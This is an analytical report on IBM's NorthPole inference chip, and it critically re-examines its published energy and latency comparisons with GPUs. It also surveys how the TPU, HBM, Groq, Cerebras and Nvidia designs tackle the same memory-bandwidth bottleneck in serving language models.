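The server produced 28,356 tokens per second. Each user waited 0.988 milliseconds per token, and the 16 cards together drew 672 watts. Modha announced the result with two comparisons: 72.7 times better energy efficiency than a 4-nanometre GPU, and 46.9 times lower latency than a 5-nanometre one. These are two different GPUs, an H100 and an L4, under very different loads. The measurements that Appuswamy and colleagues published allow other comparisons:

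| Processor | Users | Watts per card | Tokens per second per card | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's energy advantage | NorthPole's latency advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 28 | 42 | 1,772 | 0.988 | 42.19 | – | – |
| H100 | 1 | 700 | 406 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 72.7× | 2.5× |
| H100 | 16 | 700 | 3,347 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 8.8× | 4.8× |
| A100 | 64 | 400 | 3,190 | 20.06 | 7.98 | 5.3× | 20.3× |
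| L40S | 64 | 350 | 3,002 | 21.32 | 8.58 | 4.9× | 21.6× |
| L4 | 64 | 72 | 1,381 | 46.34 | 19.18 | 2.2× | 46.9× |

The figure of 72.7 compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one. With 16 users, the H100 produces eight times as many tokens per second as it does with one, and NorthPole's energy advantage falls to 8.8. That is still large, and NorthPole is also 4.8 times faster for each user. The 16 NorthPole cards together draw slightly less power than one H100, so the comparison is reasonably fair on energy, but they contain more than four times as many transistors.

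The group tested each of the other GPUs on its own with 64 users, but did not run that test on the H100. More users would probably have raised the H100's efficiency further and made each user wait longer. This trade-off can be large, as with the L4, which comes within a factor of 2.2 of NorthPole on energy but takes 46 milliseconds per token.

Appuswamy and colleagues do not report how NorthPole performs with a single user, where Modha's argument should be strongest. A single user's token would occupy one layer at a time while the other cards were idle. If that user still waited 0.988 milliseconds and the cards still drew 672 watts, the server would produce 1.5 tokens per second per watt, only 2.6 times the H100's figure for one user. Idle cards would draw less power, so the true advantage may be larger. But the group concludes that its system is "most efficient for high-throughput applications",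 because a user has to run all of it.

The group measured NorthPole's power but used one fixed figure for each GPU, because it could not measure GPU power at different batch sizes. Appuswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. An H100 serving one user leaves most of its arithmetic units idle, and if it drew 350 watts instead of 700, the efficiency ratio of 72.7 would fall to about 36. The power figures also exclude both systems' host servers. NorthPole's host had two Xeon processors and 512 GB of DRAM, and its tasks included turning text into tokens and feeding each new token back to the first card.

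### Bandwidth or precision

The GPUs used 4-bit weights but 16-bit activations, because the group knew of no GPU software for 4-bit activations. NorthPole used 4 bits for nearly everything. Appuswamy and colleagues still attribute NorthPole's performance "primarily" to its on-chip memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second per chip, and only secondarily to lower precision.

They are probably right that precision matters less, at least when serving one user. Most of the memory traffic is then weights, which were 4-bit on both NorthPole and the GPUs. But their measurements do not show that bandwidth explains the rest. Three billion 4-bit weights occupy 1.5 GB, which an H100 can read from its HBM in about 0.45 milliseconds. The H100 took 2.46 milliseconds per token, so reading weights accounts for less than a fifth of that time. When the group spread the model over four H100s, which have four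 times the memory bandwidth, the time per token rose slightly, to 2.65 milliseconds.

The energy figures support the same conclusion. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading the weights takes 0.06 joules. The group's figure of 700 watts for 2.46 milliseconds comes to 1.7 joules, nearly thirty times as much.

The H100 probably spent much of its time starting and coordinating many small operations. NorthPole's fixed schedule avoids this work, so it may have contributed as much to NorthPole's lead over the H100 as its memory did. The L4 fits Modha's account better. Its DRAM delivers 300 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights takes 5 of the 9.3 milliseconds it needs per token for one user, and adding cards did shorten the time per token.

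### From neuroscience to mathematics

As the chips moved away from imitating neurons, Modha changed how he explained them. In 2014 he had contrasted computers with the brain. In October 2023 he called NorthPole both "brain-inspired" and "silicon-optimized", and wrote that because gains from physics were slowing, designers should look to "mathematics (architecture)". In 2025 he ranked the "intrinsic mathematical potential of the architecture" above neuroscience, in a remark published in the PNAS article *Can neuromorphic computing help reduce AI's high energy cost?* In his farewell post of July 2026, he credited the group with new principles of computer architecture "beyond von Neumann".

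The newer wording describes NorthPole better. The Next Platform wrote that the chip looked more like the AI processors from Graphcore, SambaNova and Cerebras than a descendant of TrueNorth. Neural Loop noted that engineers had used 8-bit networks since about 2017 without mentioning biology, and that a research chip called Eyeriss spread its memory among its processing units in 2016. Ottati did not think the labels mattered much, and he called NorthPole excellent engineering.

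### "Architecture trumps Moore's law"

Modha drew this slogan from the ResNet-50 results, in which a 12-nanometre chip beat a 4-nanometre one on both the energy and space metrics. On that task, NorthPole's design did matter more than several generations of smaller transistors. The language-model test also supports him, since NorthPole achieved even its 2.2-fold advantage over the L4 with an older manufacturing process.

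But "architecture" here covers much more than the placement of memory. NorthPole also gains from low precision and from leaving out what training and general-purpose computing require. GPU designers have made some of the same changes. If NorthPole's 571 images per joule is 25 times the V100's figure, the V100 processed about 23 images per joule, and the H100 processed five times as many as the V100. Some of that improvement came from smaller transistors and some from better support for low-precision numbers, so comparing GPUs with NorthPole does not separate the effects of architecture from those of Moore's law.

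NorthPole also depends more on Moore's law than a GPU does for memory capacity, because it uses only SRAM and cannot grow in area, so each chip could hold more of a model only if SRAM became denser.

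## 2017 to 2026: how other accelerator designers dealt with the same bottleneck

LeCun and Dally criticized TrueNorth's accuracy, but other chip designers have mostly worked on the bottleneck without responding to Modha. Google's engineers did not mention TrueNorth when they surveyed related hardware in 2017, and Ma and Patterson do not mention NorthPole in their 2026 article on inference hardware. Their work still bears on his claim because they diagnose much the same problem but choose different remedies.

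### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres, so it built an inference chip in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes this first TPU, which Google had been using since 2015. The TPU kept activations in a 24-megabyte buffer on the chip but read its weights from DRAM on the same card, at only 34 gigabytes per second.

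The TPU had 65,536 multipliers in a 256 by 256 grid. Each multiplier held a weight while activations moved from cell to cell, so the chip could read a number from memory once and use it in 256 multiplications. Jouppi and colleagues chose this layout because reading a large SRAM takes much more power than arithmetic. They were applying Modha's first claim even to memory on the same chip as the multipliers.

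They then measured six applications that made up 95% of Google's inference work. Memory bandwidth limited four of them, and those four accounted for about 90% of the TPUs' use. The chip needed to perform about 1,350 operations for every byte of weights it read to keep its multipliers busy, but these applications required between 64 and 200. One of them ran at 3.7 trillion operations per second on a chip capable of 92 trillion. In the group's performance model, a clock four times faster made almost no difference to these four.

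Jouppi and colleagues modelled a TPU with the graphics memory used in Nvidia's K80, a GPU of the same period, which would have raised the TPU's memory bandwidth more than fivefold. In the model, applications ran 2.6 times faster on average, or 1.9 times after allowing for time spent communicating with the host computer. Weighting the applications by how much Google used them raised these figures to 3.9 and 3.2. The faster memory would have added about 10 watts to a 40-watt chip.

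This strongly supports Modha's diagnosis, and it comes from engineers with no stake in his chips. But they would have fixed most of the problem with better memory on a separate chip.

Google also found that it could not rely on ever larger batches. Some of its engineers had expected in 2014 that interactive services would wait for big batches, but developers insisted on fast responses. One application had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which limited the K80 to batches of 16 and 37% of its best throughput. The TPU could reach 80% of its best within the same limit, with batches of 200.

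The largest of the six networks had 100 million weights, or 100 megabytes at 8 bits each, so any one network's weights would fit on a single NorthPole chip. Keeping all weights on chip was a realistic plan at the time, and others had proposed it for designs that didn't use spikes. Jouppi and colleagues cite DaDianNao, a 2014 design with 36 megabytes of on-chip DRAM for weights. Its designers wanted to connect enough of these chips to avoid external memory, but they never manufactured the chip.

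### Moving fewer bits, or moving them faster

Dally worked on reducing the amount of data. With Horowitz and Pedram, whose energy figures for DRAM and SRAM appear earlier, he co-authored EIE, a 2016 design for running compressed networks. The compression method dropped very small weights, which cut the number of weights about tenfold, and then encoded the rest more compactly. EIE held the compressed weights in SRAM, so Dally plainly shared Modha's view that DRAM accesses use a lot of energy. He has also stressed reducing the energy used by arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues cite a 2016 talk by Dally for the figure that multiplying 8-bit integers takes a sixth of the energy of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers.

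GPU makers have kept memory separate from the processor and made it much faster. Nvidia's current Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and reads it at 22 terabytes per second, according to 3DTested. That is more than six times the H100's bandwidth and exceeds the 13 terabytes per second that a NorthPole chip gets from its own SRAM, so on-chip memory no longer always has more bandwidth than a GPU's separate memory.

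NorthPole still has nearly six times as much bandwidth per watt as Rubin's memory, even when the power for NorthPole's arithmetic is included. Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack delivering 1.6 terabytes per second draws 40 watts. At that rate, Rubin's memory alone would need about 540 watts, while a whole NorthPole card running a language model typically draws less than 55.

HBM is also expensive. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM became cheaper until a general surge in memory prices in 2026. They also call today's standard AI chip, which has abundant arithmetic and many HBM stacks, "a mismatch to LLM Decode inference". Decode is the stage in which a model writes tokens one by one, after the prefill stage, in which it processes the whole prompt at once. Both researchers work at Google, whose own TPUs follow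 the standard design.

Their proposed remedies mostly keep dense memory and change its surroundings:

- **Stacked memory and logic.** Designers could put arithmetic units in the bottom layer of an HBM stack. Bandwidth would stay the same, but the shorter path would cut power by a factor of two to three. A custom stack with a wider connection could raise bandwidth too. Stacks are hard to cool, though decode needs so little arithmetic that the logic could run slowly.
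- **High-bandwidth flash.** A stack of flash memory could hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as HBM. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to start a read, so it could store weights but not KV caches.
- **Faster links between chips.** A large model needs many chips, which exchange small messages during decode. The delay of each message then matters more than the bandwidth of the link.

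Like Modha's remedy, stacking shortens the distance between memory and arithmetic, but it uses DRAM instead of SRAM. Ma and Patterson are more sceptical of putting processors on the memory chip itself, because programmers would have to divide a language model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. They think the idea may work for phones, which run smaller models for one user.

### Large models outgrow SRAM

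Ma and Patterson call chips that rely on SRAM alone "insufficient". Cerebras and Groq, both founded about a decade ago, filled very large chips with SRAM to avoid DRAM, and Cerebras made a single chip from a whole silicon wafer. Ma and Patterson consider this approach plausible for the networks of that time, but language models then outgrew the on-chip memory, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

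Two trends make the problem worse. Many new models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of weights (256 in DeepSeek-V3) but use only a few for each token. The chips have to store all of them, so the need for memory grows much faster than the need for arithmetic. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text, which enlarge the KV cache. Because models increasingly don't use everything they store, they are less suited to a design that devotes half its transistors to SRAM.

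### IBM's rack of 288 cards

In November 2025 Modha's group responded to the shortage of memory by adding chips. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* describes a rack of 18 ordinary servers with 16 NorthPole cards each. The rack needs only air cooling and fits within a 40-kilowatt power budget, so a company could install it in an existing data centre. The cores of its 288 chips hold about 55 gigabytes in total, less than a single stack of the newest HBM can hold.

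The group ran Granite-3.3-8b-instruct, an IBM model with 8 billion weights, using 4 bits for weights and 8 for activations and caches. Each of the model's 40 layers took two cards and the output layer took four, for a total of 84 cards in six servers. As in the 2024 test, only a token's activations travelled between cards, and standard server connections were fast enough for that. The layout avoids the problem that worried Ma and Patterson about dividing a model, at least for models made of a simple sequence of layers.

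Accuracy held up better than in the 2024 test. After up to two weeks of further training on eight H100s, the quantized model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, against 56.4 for the original.

The performance figures for one copy of the model were as follows:

| | 2,048 tokens per user | 4,096 tokens per user |
|---|---|---|
| Users at once | 28 | 14 |
| Time between tokens | 2.8 ms | 2.8 ms |
| Output tokens per second | 10,341 | 5,098 |
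| Energy per token, servers included | 0.97 J | about 2 J |

The group measured 10.0 kilowatts for the six servers. The table is based on the assumption that they drew the same power in both cases. A full rack could run three copies for 84 users, at an estimated 30 kilowatts. Much of the energy goes to the host computers, since six of these servers draw 3.7 kilowatts even when idle.

Per token, the larger model needed 14 times as much card time as the 3-billion-weight model of 2024, though it had only 2.7 times as many weights. 8-bit activations, which halve NorthPole's speed, account for a factor of about two. Most of the rest probably comes from idle cards. A token passes through about 81 stages, one after another, and each user can have only one token in progress during decode. With 28 users, at least 53 stages are idle at any moment. More users would fill them, but, as in 2024, the chips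 have no room for more KV caches.

This removes most of the energy advantage NorthPole had in 2024. The group gives no GPU measurements for the 8-billion-weight model, but scaling up its earlier H100 result for 16 users by model size gives about 0.56 joules per token for the GPU alone. NorthPole's 84 cards would use about 0.4 joules per token if each drew the 50 watts the group allotted to it. The estimate is rough, and it assumes the H100 draws its full rated power, which favours NorthPole. NorthPole would still be considerably faster for each user.

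The group planned a layout for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture of experts with 120 billion weights, using 440 cards in 28 servers across two racks, but did not report running the model. The system would draw about 47 kilowatts at the power the group measured per server. The weights would take about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so one Rubin GPU could hold them and have more than 200 gigabytes left for caches.

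The group answers that many businesses do not need such models. It argues that a model with a tenth or a hundredth as many weights as the largest ones can outperform them on a narrow task and cost less, and that models under 10 billion weights already come close to the largest on targeted benchmarks. It bases these claims on other people's research and on press articles. Its own tests compare the 8-billion-weight model only with the unquantized original, so they do not show how much performance a business would lose by choosing it over a larger one.

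Small models also solve only part of the problem, because they may still have long texts to read. Both configurations in the table have room for 57,344 tokens of cache in total. The group recommends the rack for AI agents, but agents that write software often read a lot of code, and Nvidia tests its hardware for them with a context of 100,000 tokens. The cache for even one context of that length would not fit on the 84 cards as IBM set them up. The group hopes to run IBM's newer Granite 4.0 models, which it says suit NorthPole's on-chip memory well.

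### Groq, Cerebras and Nvidia

Nvidia has given on-chip memory its strongest commercial support. In December 2025 it paid Groq $20 billion to license its technology and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and president, Sunny Madra (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). The licence is non-exclusive (CRN, 2026, *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*). Former Groq engineers have since sued the company's board over the deal (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

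Groq does not seem to have taken its idea from Modha. Ross was one of the engineers behind Google's TPU, and Groq was already building chips before IBM disclosed NorthPole. Even so, both designs surround their arithmetic units with SRAM and rely on a compiler to schedule every step in advance.

Nvidia's first product from the deal is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips. NVIDIA gives each chip 500 megabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, more than ten times NorthPole's:

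| | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole chip | SRAM | 0.19 GB | 13 TB/s | 0.015 ms |
| Groq 3 chip | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
| Rubin GPU | HBM4 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 13 ms |
| NorthPole rack (288 chips) | SRAM | 55 GB | 3,700 TB/s | 0.015 ms |
| Groq 3 LPX rack (256 chips) | SRAM | 128 GB | 40,000 TB/s | 0.003 ms |

The whole LPX rack holds less than half as much as one Rubin GPU, so Nvidia uses the two together. According to daily.dev's summary, the GPUs process the prompt. During decode, they also store the KV caches and compute attention, the part of each layer that reads them. The Groq chips compute the rest of each layer, including any experts. This division makes sense because weights have a fixed size, so an operator can buy enough SRAM for them, while caches grow with every user and token.

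In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that the LPX was in full production. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it produced 3,400 tokens per second running Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with a context of 100,000 tokens. That is an average of 0.3 milliseconds per token, compared with 2.8 milliseconds for NorthPole on a model a quarter of the size. The first customer, the cloud company Nebius, planned to have its racks running later in 2026.

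These results support Modha's claim about waiting time, on a far larger model than NorthPole has run. They provide little evidence about energy. Nvidia advertises ten times more revenue per watt from adding the racks, but this projection depends on charging more for fast tokens. Each Groq 3 chip also has only a twenty-fifth of a Rubin GPU's computing performance, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026), so the 256 chips in a rack roughly equal ten GPUs.

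Nvidia senior director Dion Harris said the new Groq chips were not meant to replace GPUs, according to *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, planned to give Groq chips about a quarter of the data-centre space for coding and to fill the rest with Vera Rubin systems.

Cerebras has found a similar place in the market. 财联社 reports that Cerebras chips power OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode, which promises 750 tokens per second, and that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, plans to combine its racks with those chips. Customers are therefore paying for memory close to arithmetic, mainly where a person or an agent is waiting for the answer.

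### Spyre and the flight tests

IBM has not turned NorthPole into a product. The Next Platform urged it to do so in 2023, when AI chips were scarce, but the NorthPole group still called the card a research prototype in November 2025. IBM does sell businesses another AI accelerator, Spyre, which came from a different line of research and has a conventional memory design. Each Spyre card has 128 gigabytes of low-power DRAM outside the processor chip, more than twice what the cores of the entire NorthPole rack can hold.

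NorthPole's latest trials have been in flight. In June 2026 Modha linked to an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, on flight tests of IBM's AI processor. In July he listed among his group's collaborations a project by Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, its advanced aircraft division, on using AI and sensors to intercept fighters. He published no speed or power measurements from either. An aircraft has little power to spare, and its computer has to respond immediately to a single stream of sensor data. The networks it runs are often small enough to fit on one chip, so the capacity objection is much weaker there than in a data centre.
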